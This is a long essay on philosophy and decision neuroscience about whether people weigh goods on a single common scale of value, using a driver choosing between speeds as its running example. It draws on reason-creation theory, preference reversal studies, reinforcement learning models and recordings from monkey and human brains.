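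Chang's solution divides deliberation into two stages. At the first stage, a person considers her given reasons, which come from the facts or from her desires. If these don't settle the choice, she can create a new reason at the second stage by committing herself to some consideration. The would-be trapeze artist can commit herself to the thrill of performing, and may then have most reason to join the circus. The thrill was already a given reason, but Chang thinks one consideration can supply two reasons from different sources, as one apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force. People make themselves into particular kinds of agent by creating these reasons. Most people's identity depends on their career but not on what they eat for dinner, so they don't need to create reasons about dinner, although a great chef might.

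If the driver's two speeds are on a par, she can commit herself to her passenger's trust as a reason to stay at 60. She can do this without promising the passenger anything. A promise would give her a reason because a norm about keeping promises already applies to her, but Chang (2013) argues in *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will* that an internal commitment itself grounds the reason. The paper is about the commitments of people in love, so the commute is a more modest case than the ones it discusses.

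An old objection is that people could then give themselves reasons for anything. Samuel Clarke raised it against Thomas Hobbes, and Gerald Cohen raised it more recently against Christine Korsgaard. A Mafioso, for example, could will himself a reason to murder his rival. Chang replies that he can't, because a person can create reasons only where her given reasons don't settle the choice, and the Mafioso's given reasons clearly forbid murder. Likewise, the driver could not give herself a reason to do 80 if that added a 1 in 100 risk of death.

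Some arbitrariness remains, because by Chang's own account nobody has a reason to create one such reason instead of another. She thinks this is harmless. If the given reasons don't settle whether to tie one's shoelaces with a single loop or a double loop, one can commit to the efficiency of the first or the symmetry of the second, and neither commitment justifies anything objectionable.

The reply is persuasive about what people have reason to do, if there are given reasons and they rule out the murder. It offers less protection against mistakes, since a driver who badly wants to do 80 may convince herself that her reasons have run out when they have not. The Mafioso may also still treat his rival's death as something he has reason to bring about, and that attitude could move him to act whether or not the reason exists. Philosophers also disagree about whether the will can create reasons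 at all. Chang argues in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that appeals to social practices, principles, interests or values do not adequately explain this power.

A commitment would help explain the driver's behaviour if it lasted. Chang says that creating a reason changes what a person has most reason to do in choices beyond the original one. A driver who has committed herself to her passenger's trust should stay at 60 on later mornings when the reasons are just as evenly matched, while one who merely picks should vary. But a habit of driving at 60 would produce the same behaviour. To distinguish commitment from habit, an investigator could ask the driver about a situation that involves the same passenger but not the habit, such as whether she would lend the car to a friend who speeds.

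### Preferences that depend on the question

If people work out their exchange rates while choosing, the way in which someone asks for a preference should affect the answer. Psychologists have tested this since the late 1960s, mostly with gambles. Here is a typical pair:

| | Safer bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 4 dollars, chance 35 in 36 | 16 dollars, chance 11 in 36 |
| Lose | 1 dollar, chance 1 in 36 | 1.50 dollars, chance 25 in 36 |
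| Average result | 3.86 dollars | 3.85 dollars |

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between the bets in several such pairs, and later to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 (73 per cent) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. A person with one fixed ranking of the bets would not choose the safer bet and then demand more money for the long shot.

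The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) set out to discredit this finding. One thing they suspected was that people were careless because nothing was at stake, so they had some participants play for real money. When these participants chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 70 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for participants who did not play for real money. When those playing for real money chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet only 13 per cent of the time.

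Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic (1988) found a similar effect when they described two road safety programmes. With the first, which would cost 55 million dollars, 500 people a year would be killed or injured on the roads. With the second, which would cost 12 million, 570 would be. When people chose between the programmes, 67 per cent took the first. Other people saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally good. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied that the first programme was better.

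The first programme costs 43 million dollars more and prevents 70 more casualties, or about 614,000 dollars for each. Most people who chose between the programmes therefore acted as if preventing a casualty was worth more than that, while nearly everyone who filled in a number implied that it was worth less. The driver's figure of 21 minutes for the slower trip also came from a fill-in question, so it may be a poor guide to how she drives.

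Even an irrelevant number can affect how much people say they would pay. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked 55 students whether they would buy various goods for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then what was the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet nearly all of them valued the keyboard above a trackball, so their prices were consistent with one another even though the starting point was arbitrary. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found much weaker effects in similar experiments, so the size of the original effect is doubtful.

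Preference reversals are much better established, and they suggest that people often construct a price or an exchange rate when someone asks for one. They don't rule out a stable value underneath. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) traced about two thirds of the reversals to people setting too high a price on the long shot. A defender of the common scale could reply that the choices express a steady value and that putting it into dollars distorts it.

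The experiments give even less support to the idea that the construction is reasoned. Richardson's driver changes what she asks of herself because the new demand fits her other ends, and Chang's driver commits herself to a consideration that favours one of the speeds. The participants' answers, by contrast, changed with the form of the question, which hardly anyone would offer as a reason to value a bet or a life differently. Thinking about money may simply have drawn their attention to the larger prize. Baron and Leshner's experiment, in which people gave up some of their protected values after thinking of benefits that would justify the harm, comes closer to reasoned revision, although the experimenters had told them what to think about. Asking participants to explain their answers would not show whether they had reasoned, since people can invent reasons after choosing. A better test would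 record people's other goals first, give some of them time to deliberate, and see whether deliberating makes their answers to the two forms of the question agree and moves those answers in the direction expected from those goals.

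## The view that values shape which options are considered

In the experiments on preference reversals, the experimenters supplied the options, but the driver at 8.43 has to come up with her own. She could compare two speeds, compare two roads or wonder whether to cancel, and which of these she does may determine how fast she drives. Levi argued that an option must qualify for consideration on some basis other than being worth choosing, since otherwise deliberation would have nothing to narrow down. In her 2024 paper, Aronowitz argues that some of a person's values already influence this earlier stage, in which options come up for consideration.

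She uses *state space* to mean the units, coarse enough to plan with, into which an agent divides the world and its own possible actions. For example, "Should I work or relax?" and "Should I stay home or go somewhere?" divide the same free day differently. A person can easily fail to ask one of these questions despite fully understanding it.

Masha, the atheist who still asks "meat or dairy?" at lunch, has kept other parts of her old state space too. When she plans her week, she sets Shabbat apart from the other days and starts each day at sunset instead of midnight. Aronowitz calls her ambivalent, although the natural description is that her values are now secular and she has been slow to reorganise her thinking.

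### The argument against the simple reward theory

Aronowitz argues against what she calls the simple reward theory, which holds that to value something is to receive reward in situations connected with its existence or well-being. On this theory, if Masha cooks fish and noodles for her sister, she values her sister because her brain generates reward when her sister is there and happy. A richer version adds learned values, so that ordering an ice cream has value before anyone tastes it. In both versions, the state space only describes the situations in which reward arrives and is not part of what the person values.

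The argument against it has four steps:

1. The way people divide up possibilities carries information about their values that nobody could work out from what rewards them now.
2. This information is not noise. It has intelligible causes in a person's history and surroundings.
3. If the divisions merely reflected reward, a person's current rewards would be both the source of her divisions and the best guide to them. By the first two steps, they are neither.
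4. The best explanation is that the divisions are themselves part of valuing.

For some machines the simple theory is correct. Suppose engineers build an agent to get out of hedge mazes quickly. They fix the reward first, with a lot for escaping and a small penalty for time spent. Then they look for the division $c$ with the highest worth:

$$\text{worth of } c = U(\pi_c) - K(c)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the best plan the agent can make using the division, $U$ is the expected reward from that plan, and $K$ is the penalty for computing with it. A machine that walks the maze needs only a flat floor plan. One that trims the hedges has to represent their height, and one that clears the paths has to represent the weight of the objects on them. Someone who saw only the three state spaces could guess which machine had which goal, but the engineers would learn nothing from the guess because they derived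 each state space from a reward they had already chosen.

People's divisions also have other sources, and Aronowitz relies on research into how people divide a stream of events. Most people mark a boundary when a scene moves from indoors to outdoors. Other boundaries depend on language. Gerwien and von Stutterheim (2018) had French and German speakers watch videos and press a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when a moving figure changed direction, where French tends to use a new verb and German keeps the same one.

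This is decent evidence that people don't derive their divisions from what currently rewards them, but much weaker evidence for the first step. A key press when someone turns towards the stairs may reveal something about French grammar, but it doesn't obviously reveal what the viewer cares about. The argument needs cases like Masha's, and Aronowitz says she could not find any study that looked for them. She infers that they exist from findings that memory stores the boundaries between events and often fails to update when a person learns something new.

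### Why the argument applies only to limited agents

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, a coarse option is worth the average of the finer options inside it, weighted by their probability. If the driver thinks she is equally likely to do 60 or 80 on the back road, then "take the back road" is worth halfway between what those two options are worth. Regrouping the options never changes their worth, and an agent that could do all the sums would have no reason to stop at the coarse groups. Aronowitz therefore says that her argument does not apply to ideal agents.

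Real agents can't keep revising their state space forever, and each revision takes a lot of work. Every time Masha's values changed, she would have to find a new way of dividing up her week and then translate everything she had learned under the old one. If she later returned to her religion, she would have to do it all again. Quick revision is also risky, because a new division can change her values, which can then change the division again, and the cycle can repeat. It may therefore be sensible for the way she plans to lag somewhat behind changes in what rewards her.

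### A comparison that never takes place

Suppose the driver asks herself "motorway or back road?" and chooses the back road because there are roadworks on the motorway. She then drives at 80 km/h, like the cars around her. She never compared 80 with 60, so she never weighed safety against time. She might still have the earlier exchange rate of 3 minutes per 1 in 10 million. At that rate, the trip at 60 counts as 23 minutes (20 minutes of driving and 3 for the risk), and the trip at 80 counts as 24 (15 and 9). The exchange rate therefore correctly predicts that she would choose 60 if anyone asked her, but not that she drives at 80.

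Someone who believes in a common scale could reply that the scale determined which question she considered. Leaving speed out of her planning makes this trip worse by the equivalent of one minute. If thinking about speed is more trouble than that, then by the engineers' formula she has the right state space, and she never used her weights because the weights themselves made it not worth the trouble. This resembles Sripada's account of how people select shortcuts.

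The reply can be tested, though. If ice multiplies every risk by ten, the trip at 60 is equivalent to 50 minutes for her and the trip at 80 to 105, so leaving speed out now makes her the equivalent of 55 minutes worse off. A driver whose state space follows from her weights should start thinking about speed when the road freezes. If she knows about the ice and still considers only whether to take the motorway or the back road, her state space probably came from something other than her weights.

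Another test is to change the question without changing the stakes. If the passenger asks, out of curiosity, "Do you usually do sixty or eighty here?", a driver who had already weighed the two speeds has no reason to change hers. A driver who had never compared them might slow down, even though she has learned nothing new about the road and gives her goals the same weight as before.

A state space also limits what an agent can learn. Moneta, Grossman and Schuck (2024) describe how the brain's representation of the current task lets the same option have different values in different contexts. A driver can take advantage of this only if her state space distinguishes the contexts. Suppose the rewards from her trips, counting both the time and any frights, are as follows:

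| | 60 km/h | 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Alone (4 trips in 5) | 1 | 2 |
| With a passenger (1 trip in 5) | 3 | 0 |
| Average over all trips | 1.4 | 1.6 |

A driver whose states include whether she has a passenger learns to drive at 80 when alone and 60 with a passenger. A driver who treats "driving to work" as a single state learns to drive at 80 every time, because that speed has the higher average reward, even though it brings her no reward when she has a passenger. The two drivers have identical rewards, so only the way they divide situations into states explains why one of them puts safety first when she has a passenger.

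### Whether a division is a value

A critic could accept all this and say that the division is a belief or a habit, and that calling it a value only causes confusion.

Belief is a poor explanation of how people sort their options. Aronowitz imagines Hamza, who always picks the option that helps birds most, buying windows for his apartment. He sorts them into single-pane and double-pane and buys double-pane, because single-pane windows are on average slightly worse for birds. A visible coating would make much more difference. Hamza knows this, but he never sorts the windows by coating. He isn't missing any facts, and the question he sorts by, "single or double?", can't be true or false.

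Habit is a more serious rival explanation. Masha may ask "meat or dairy?" the way people keep reaching for a light switch after it has been moved. Aronowitz explains Masha's case by the slowness of memory, but that would preserve a habit just as well as a value. Her old religion shows up in her week and her days as well as her lunches, which supports Aronowitz, since values apply across many situations. But a religious upbringing also teaches many separate habits. A more informative test would be to put a cheeseburger in front of Masha before she has had a chance to ask herself anything. Any reluctance would mean the old rule still matters to her, whereas if she ate it happily, the rule would survive only in the questions she asks.

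Aronowitz prefers her own description mainly because of what it implies such people should do. The simple theory implies that Hamza cares fully about birds and should sort his windows differently, while hers implies that he partly doesn't care and could become consistent by changing either the sorting or the caring. She also imagines Zaid, who picks up from his brother the habit of taking birds into account when he plans. She thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about them, though she isn't sure this verdict is intuitive. Even if it is right, it is about what Zaid has reason to do, and a psychologist could predict his choices just as well by calling his new way of planning a habit.

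When explaining a choice, how the options came to be divided matters more than what the division is called. Some divisions do reflect what matters to the agent. Caring about people partly means noticing what affects them, so a driver who never thinks about how her speed affects her passenger seems to care a little less than she would say. But she may be considering only which route to take because her navigation app lists routes but not speeds. In that case the division affects her choice just as much, but it reveals more about the app's designers than about her.

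### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Aronowitz keeps reward and learned values and adds another carrier of value. Hayden and Niv (2021) propose a more radical change in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. They doubt that the brain ordinarily chooses between options by representing their worth on a common scale, though they accept that it can do so when necessary. Much of their paper disputes the usual interpretation of brain recordings, but they also argue from how some learning algorithms work.

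Where Q-learning stores estimates of reward, a policy-gradient algorithm stores only tendencies to act, and adjusts them after seeing how things went. If a single number $\theta$ represents the driver's tendency towards 80 km/h, the probability that she drives at 80 is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. After a trip that brought a total reward of $R$, the algorithm changes $\theta$ as follows, where $\alpha$ is again the learning rate:

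$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \begin{cases} \alpha R\,(1-p) & \text{if she drove at 80} \\ -\alpha R\,p & \text{if she drove at 60} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a trip at 60 brings a reward of 2 and a trip at 80 brings 1. She starts with $\theta = 0$, so both speeds are equally likely, and her learning rate is 0.1. If she drives at 60, $\theta$ falls to −0.1 and the probability of 80 drops from 50 to 47.5 per cent. If she drives at 80, $\theta$ rises to 0.05 and the probability of 80 to about 51.2 per cent. Trying either speed makes it more likely, but $\theta$ changes twice as much when she tries 60. With small enough adjustments and enough trips, she will almost certainly end up driving at 60 nearly every time. Nothing in her then records that the rewards were 2 and 1, and she would also have learned to drive at 60 if they had been 20 and 19.

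In Hayden and Niv's example, four actions pay 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An agent that learns tendencies may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so that it always takes the third action. These weights don't show that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second pays twice as much as the first. Sripada illustrates their point with rock-paper-scissors, where the best policy is to play each move a third of the time. The three weights are instructions for playing, and they would be the same if the players doubled the stakes.

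Some evidence suggests that people learn this way. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015), which Hayden and Niv describe, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, although it was clearly worth less. They could have stored a tendency to choose the better option in each pair, or a value for each option relative to its partner. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a single scale covering both pairs than against stored values in general. Coddington (2023) reports evidence from animals that dopamine, a chemical messenger often linked to learned values, can regulate the learning of tendencies directly.

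### The scale in the reward signal

In *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making*, Sripada gives two replies. The first is that an optimal policy by definition brings the most expected reward, so the learned tendencies do convey information about value. This is true, but they convey little. Weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 show that no action is better than the third, but they don't rank the other three or show how much each action is worth, and Sripada himself requires a common scale to represent magnitudes.

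His second reply is better. The size of each adjustment depends on $R$, which is a magnitude. The push towards 60 was twice as large as the push towards 80 because the reward was twice as large, and a ranking of the two trips alone could not have determined that ratio. $R$ also adds up rewards of different kinds, so it serves as a common scale while the agent is learning.

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reach the same conclusion independently. They point out that $R$ estimates the action's value, meaning all the reward that follows from it, and that the immediate reward cannot generally replace it. The driver receives nothing at the moment she accelerates, so an algorithm that used only the immediate reward would teach her nothing about arriving on time. Reward and value are the same in many laboratory tasks, which obscures the difference, because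 these tasks consist of single choices that are rewarded immediately. In a policy-gradient algorithm the estimate is "volatile", meaning that the agent uses it to adjust its tendencies and then discards it. Some variants never represent value directly, but one can still calculate it from what they store.

Hayden and Niv had already conceded that reinforcement learning requires a common scale for reward, since an agent cannot add up different kinds of reward without one. But they deny that these rewards must be as consistent as economists' values. So the two sides disagree less about learning than the titles of their papers suggest.

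The reply depends on the brain learning from reward. Sripada argues that every reinforcement learning algorithm uses a common scale and that many areas of psychology show signs of such learning, which he takes as strong evidence for his view. But Fox and Loewenstein explain that the first point is unsurprising because the standard framework defines the problem as maximising a sum of rewards, so any method of solving it will involve value. Whether animals face that problem is a separate question. In some models of habit, an action gets stronger because the agent has performed it recently, regardless of the outcome. A driver who learned her speed that way would have used no reward signal, and Sripada acknowledges that such explanations are still viable.

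Even if the reply is right about learning, a driver with a strong tendency towards 60 may not represent what either speed is worth when choosing between them. Learning and choosing can also be separate in the brain, as Miller and colleagues found in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, although the reviewers warned that other tasks might give a different result.

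Tendencies learned from experience have a further problem with safety. A driver who makes this trip 500 times a year for 40 years makes it 20,000 times. Driving at 80 instead of 60 every time adds about 1 in 250 to her chance of a fatal crash over those years. Of 250 such drivers, 249 would save five minutes on every trip and never have the extra crash, and for the remaining one it would probably come too late to teach her anything. Her own trips would thus tend to teach her to drive at 80, even if her scale of reward counted a death as enormously bad. She would have to learn to stay at 60 from near misses or other people's warnings, and her speed would depend on how strongly she reacted to those.

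## Evidence from brains and laboratory choices on a single scale

A near miss can teach the driver to slow down only if her brain registers it as bad. On the common-scale view, her brain must register it on the same scale as the minutes she saves by driving faster. Researchers look for such a scale in brain activity during choices and in the pattern of those choices.

If Sripada is right, some of this activity should rise with an option's worth, whatever kind of good it is. Two options that the chooser finds equally good should produce the same activity, and the activity that single goods produce should predict how much of one the chooser will give up for another. If Walasek and Brown are right, the activity should follow whichever covering value matters at the time. The same item could produce a strong response under one goal and a weak one under another, with no fixed rate of exchange between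 the two goals. The other three views imply much less about what a recording should look like.

### Monkeys choosing between drinks

The best-known recordings come from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) let monkeys choose between two drinks in varying amounts. If a monkey chooses one drop of drink A over up to three drops of drink B, hesitates at four, and takes B when there is more, it values one drop of A about as much as four drops of B. One session with water and Kool-Aid produced roughly this exchange rate.

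The activity of 505 of the 931 neurons, or 54 per cent, varied with the offer. Fewer than 5 per cent had activity that depended on where the offer appeared or which movement the monkey made. The second figure matters because a neuron that only prepared a movement to the left would also be more active whenever the better drink was on the left.

*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) describes three groups of these cells. Some signal the worth of one drink on offer, others the worth of the drink the monkey chooses, and others which drink it chooses. The second group is the most relevant to the common scale because, at an exchange rate of four to one, such a cell should respond about equally when the monkey takes one drop of A and when it takes four drops of B, although the two differ in taste and amount.

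Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, a summary of his laboratory's recordings, describes a harder test with bundles of two juices. Suppose a monkey likes six drops of A and two of B as much as three of A and five of B. Single neurons responded similarly to bundles that the monkey liked equally, even though the amounts differed, and more strongly to a bundle it preferred, even when that bundle had less of one juice. Neurons that responded only to the amount of A would not show this pattern.

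Ranking the bundles is not enough for a common scale. The size of a neuron's response must also reflect how much each bundle is worth, and there is some evidence that it does. According to the 2017 study, the firing rate of cells that encode offered value rises in a straight line with that value, so going from two units to four adds as many spikes as going from four to six.

### What else the neurons could be tracking

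Hayden and Niv accept that the activity of many neurons correlates with how much an option is worth, but they doubt that these neurons represent worth. One reason is that the response to an option often depends on the alternative. In recordings that Tremblay and Schultz published in 1999, neurons responded weakly to option B when the alternative was the better A, and strongly when it was the worse C. A response that changes with the alternative looks like the result of a comparison, whereas a common scale is supposed to supply the values being compared.

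Later recordings partly answer this. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, offered three juices in different pairs and found that a neuron's response to one juice typically did not change with the other juice on offer. Hayden and Niv know of this result but think most findings contradict it. The findings may be compatible if neurons adjust to the range of offers across a whole session but not to the alternative on a single trial.

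Neurons do adjust in this way, but the 2017 study found that changing the range of offers did not change monkeys' preferences. Something in the circuit must therefore correct for the adjustment, because comparing spikes alone would lead to bad choices. Suppose that a neuron can add at most 20 spikes a second. If offers of juice A are worth between 0 and 4 units, a neuron for A can add five spikes per unit. If offers of juice B are worth between 0 and 10 units, a similar neuron for B can add only two spikes per unit. An offer of A worth 2 units then produces ten spikes and an offer of B worth 4 units produces eight, so a monkey that simply compared spikes would choose A, which is worth half as much. The finding supports a stable exchange rate between the juices, but researchers can't infer a drink's value from a single neuron without knowing what else was on offer.

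The neurons also change what they represent. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, report that a neuron tied to one good becomes tied to a different good when the context changes. In *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* (2019), which covers 786 neurons in two monkeys, some neurons coded the worth of a particular juice, while others coded the worth of whichever option took more effort to obtain, or whichever took less. The monkey's brain therefore seems to set up the comparison afresh for each task, rather than permanently assigning each neuron to one good.

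The brain apparently does not separate valuing options from comparing them, even when an experimenter presents them one at a time. Hayden and Niv describe studies that used this method, which should give the cleanest measure of the first option's value because there is nothing yet to compare it with. Brain activity during the first offer correlated with its value, but also carried information about how likely the animal was to end up choosing it. Activity during the second offer correlated with the difference in value between the two.

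Another possibility is that the neurons represent which option is present, and that their activity matches its value only by chance because so few options were tested. With only three drinks, an arbitrary code will make some neurons fire most for the best drink and least for the worst, and others the reverse. Recordings contain both kinds, along with many neurons that show no relation to value. In 2016, Rich and Wallis used orbitofrontal activity to identify, at better than chance, which of four amounts of juice between 0.05 and 0.30 ml a picture signaled. But a program that has learned four patterns for four amounts would work just as well if the patterns only identified the amounts without ranking them by value.

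Hayden and Niv propose a test that neurons would fail if they carried only labels for the options. A monkey learns that each of two pictures predicts 0.1 ml of juice, then sees both together for the first time. If the neurons represent worth, they should respond as they do to a picture that predicts 0.2 ml. The monkey cannot have a label for the combination because it has never seen it before. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this. Passing the test would be impressive, but with a single juice it would show only that the brain adds up juice. Supporting a common scale would require the same result for a new combination of different kinds of goods.

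Attention is harder to deal with, since people and monkeys look longer at what they want. Experimenters can also make people prefer a snack by directing more attention to it, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes along with the preference, even though the snack itself stays the same. Hayden and Niv take this to suggest that the neurons follow preference rather than worth. A defender can answer that the snack is now worth more to the person. That may be right, but then we can judge its worth only from the preference, and "she chose it because she valued it more" risks becoming empty again. Hayden and Niv call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem.

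A quantity can also track an option's value even if no one has calculated that value. Hayden and Niv's example is a swarm of honeybees looking for a new home. Possible sites differ in about 20 features, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout checks only three or four of these features, and does so badly, then signals her impression to the others. The sites then compete for followers. A scientist who recorded the scouts' signals would find that they correlated with the sites' quality, though no bee had assessed any site as a whole.

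These objections weaken the claim that the orbitofrontal cortex holds a permanent scale of worth, but they do less damage to the claim that it compares options by worth within a task. An arbitrary code for three drinks does not obviously predict that two different mixtures of juice will produce the same response exactly when the monkey likes them equally. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, favour the rival view that the region represents the structure of a task, from which an animal can predict outcomes, including their value. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) still lists many findings in support of the value theory. For example, neurons that respond to the smell of a juice respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of it, which should not happen if they only give the smell a fixed label.

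### Many goods in one region

Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue, each containing many neurons. Neuroeconomists including Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher take this evidence to show a common currency. *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* summarizes it in three findings about the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Activity in these regions rises with the expected value of what people see, it does so for food, money, attractive faces, consumer goods, social gains and moral outcomes, and it predicts people's choices among such goods or the rates at which they trade one for another.

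People tend to quote the second finding, but it proves the least. A block of tissue could contain separate, unconnected sets of neurons for food and money, and the scanner would still show the same block becoming active for both. These regions also become active in a great many experiments, as Walasek and Brown point out, so activity there is weak evidence of any particular process.

Walasek and Brown describe a study in which activity in part of this region tracked the rate at which people traded money for a look at attractive faces. Suppose that activity in a person's brain rises by 0.2 units for each extra dollar and by 0.6 for each extra face. If the activity reflects a common scale, she should give up about three dollars to see a face. Two unconnected sets of neurons would match this rate only by chance. Attention might also produce the match, since she may well attend three times as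 much to something she would pay three times as much for. A correct prediction therefore rules out separate, unrelated codes, but it doesn't establish what the shared quantity is.

Walasek and Brown also object that a chooser with no common scale can look as if she had one. They cite a rule by which people choose using only the attribute on which the options vary most. For example, if one route scores 0.9 out of 1 for safety and 0.5 for time, and another scores 0.8 for both, the rule selects the second because the routes differ more on time. Adding the scores also selects the second, by 1.6 to 1.4. The two methods always agree when there are two options and two equally weighted attributes, because the larger difference also decides which sum is higher. Activity in a brain that followed the rule would therefore correlate with the total, even though the brain never calculated it.

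But the example also shows why the objection is weak. To say that the routes differ *more* on time than on safety, the chooser has to compare a difference in minutes with a difference in risk. The chooser can do this because the routes have scores from 0 to 1, which somebody had to assign. Critics whom Walasek and Brown quote made much the same point, that the rule fails when the goods differ in kind.

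People may also differ in how they compare options. Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek (2024), in *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, found that activity in the striatum matched whichever strategy best explained a person's own choices. For some people it reflected a comparison of whole options, and for others a comparison of one attribute at a time. This complicates the view that striatal activity represents the worth of an option, but it does not count against a common scale, because both strategies need comparable units. With the driver's earlier weights, 60 km/h is 0.12 better on safety and 0.10 worse on time, a net advantage of 0.02. Subtracting the other option's total value from that of 60 km/h (0.74 − 0.72) gives the same result.

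### Asking people for the worst item

In most experiments on choice, people pick the item they like best, so the most rewarding item also best fits the goal. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated reward from fit by sometimes asking people to pick the worst item. If someone rates three snacks at 9, 5 and 2 and is asked for the worst, she should pick the 2, which best fits the goal but has the lowest reward.

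In three behavioural studies and one brain-imaging study, Frömer and colleagues found that how well an item fit the person's goal explained choices and brain activity better than its reward did. Earlier experiments could not separate the two, because the more rewarding items were always the ones that better fit the goal. Some of the brain activity that researchers had interpreted as an item's worth may therefore have reflected how well it fit the goal. Frömer and colleagues also found separate signals of expected reward.

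Castegnetti and colleagues (2021) used more ordinary goals in *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*. Thirty people judged how useful each of 120 items would be for starting a fire and for anchoring a boat. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. Usefulness was also only weakly correlated with price (−0.06 for fires and 0.17 for anchors), so a brain response that follows usefulness cannot simply be following price. The study concludes that usefulness for the current goal shapes how the brain represents an item.

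Both results support Walasek and Brown less than they seem to. A single scale can give the same object different values on different occasions. If a person wants a fire, she expects more from a dry log than from a brick, so a scale that measures what she expects to get will put the log higher. If she needs to anchor a boat the next day, the same scale will put the brick higher. Similarly, a participant who has agreed to pick the worst snack gains something by picking it correctly, if only the satisfaction of doing what the experimenter asked.

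The difficulty is that these experiments gave people one goal at a time, and the two views disagree about what happens when goals conflict. A better experiment would pay people for both, say one dollar for each point of usefulness in starting a fire and two for each point in anchoring a boat, and have them choose items to serve both goals. On the common-scale view, the activity should then follow the weighted total, and should shift by a predictable amount if the experimenter changes the payments. If people instead switch between the goals, the activity should follow one set of ratings and then the other. (Money would supply a scale that life often doesn't, so even a clear result would carry over to safety and punctuality only with some caution.)

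### Goals that compete during a movement

All of this assumes that an agent first decides what it wants and then acts. Christopoulos and Schrater (2015), in *Dynamic Integration of Value Information into a Common Probability Currency*, model agents that have to decide while moving. Their example is a footballer with the ball, whose chance to pass to an unmarked teammate may be gone in a second. In the model, each goal has its own plan of action, and the plans compete by what Christopoulos and Schrater call relative desirability:

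$$D_j = \frac{e^{-V_j/\lambda}}{\sum_i e^{-V_i/\lambda}} \times P(r_j > r_i \text{ for every other goal } i)$$

$V_j$ combines the effort and inaccuracy that remain in reaching goal $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply differences in $V_j$ between goals matter. The fraction approximates the probability that goal $j$ has the lowest $V_j$. The second factor is the probability that goal $j$ gives the largest reward.

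Suppose a person reaches towards two targets. The left one has a movement cost of 2 and the right one 3, the chance that the left one gives the larger reward is 0.3, and $\lambda$ is 1. The left target's desirability is 0.73 × 0.3 = 0.22 and the right one's is 0.27 × 0.7 = 0.19, so the left plan has 54 per cent of the total. The hand follows a mixture of the two plans and sets off between the targets. If it drifts left until the remaining costs are 1 and 4, the left plan's share rises to 90 per cent, and the hand goes to the left target. In simulations, the model reproduces the in-between paths people take when they must start a fast reach with several possible targets.

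This common scale is unusual because it converts both effort and reward into probabilities, rather than converting effort into reward. It is also relative, since a target becomes less desirable when a better one appears. In a recording, it could therefore look much like the neurons whose response to B depends on what accompanies it. But because the scale uses probabilities, the second factor can fail to reflect the size of a difference. If the driver is certain that 60 km/h is safer than 80, the probability that it is safer is 1, whether the gap in risk is 2 in 10 million or 2 in 10. Such a scale might guide her hands on the wheel, but it is not well suited to deciding how much safety to give up to save five minutes.

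### Choices that change with a third option

The evidence from choices alone is mostly about what happens when someone adds an option. Psychologists study the similarity effect, which Sripada's two job candidates illustrate, as well as an attraction effect and a compromise effect. Suppose drivers choose between a town road and a motorway, and someone then adds either a side street or a mountain road. The last column uses the earlier exchange rate of 3 minutes per 1 in 10 million.

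| | Time | Risk (in 10 million) | Equivalent minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town road | 20 minutes | 1 | 23 |
| Motorway | 15 minutes | 2 | 21 |
| Side street | 22 minutes | 1.5 | 26.5 |
| Mountain road | 12 minutes | 5 | 27 |

The side street is slower and more dangerous than the town road, so hardly anyone should take it, but in an attraction effect its presence makes the town road more popular. Of 100 drivers, 40 might take the town road when the only other route is the motorway, and 50 when the side street is added (the numbers are invented). Fixed totals cannot produce this, even if every driver has a different exchange rate, because a driver who chooses the town road from all three routes has placed it above the motorway and would also choose it over the motorway alone.

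The mountain road is faster and riskier than the motorway, which makes the motorway the middle option. The mountain road should draw most of its users from the motorway, because both appeal to people in a hurry. In a compromise effect, the motorway instead becomes more popular relative to the town road.

Walasek and Brown think that a third option changes which covering value people have in mind. Their emphasis on rankings offers a simple explanation of the attraction effect. With two routes, each comes first on one value and second on the other, so their ranks add up to 3 and they tie. Adding the side street leaves the town road first for safety and second for time, so its total stays at 3. The motorway is still first for time but drops to third for safety, which raises its total to 4. The useless option therefore breaks the tie in favour of the town road, which it resembles. Arrow's theorem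 leads one to expect this sort of dependence on other options from an agent that has only rankings.

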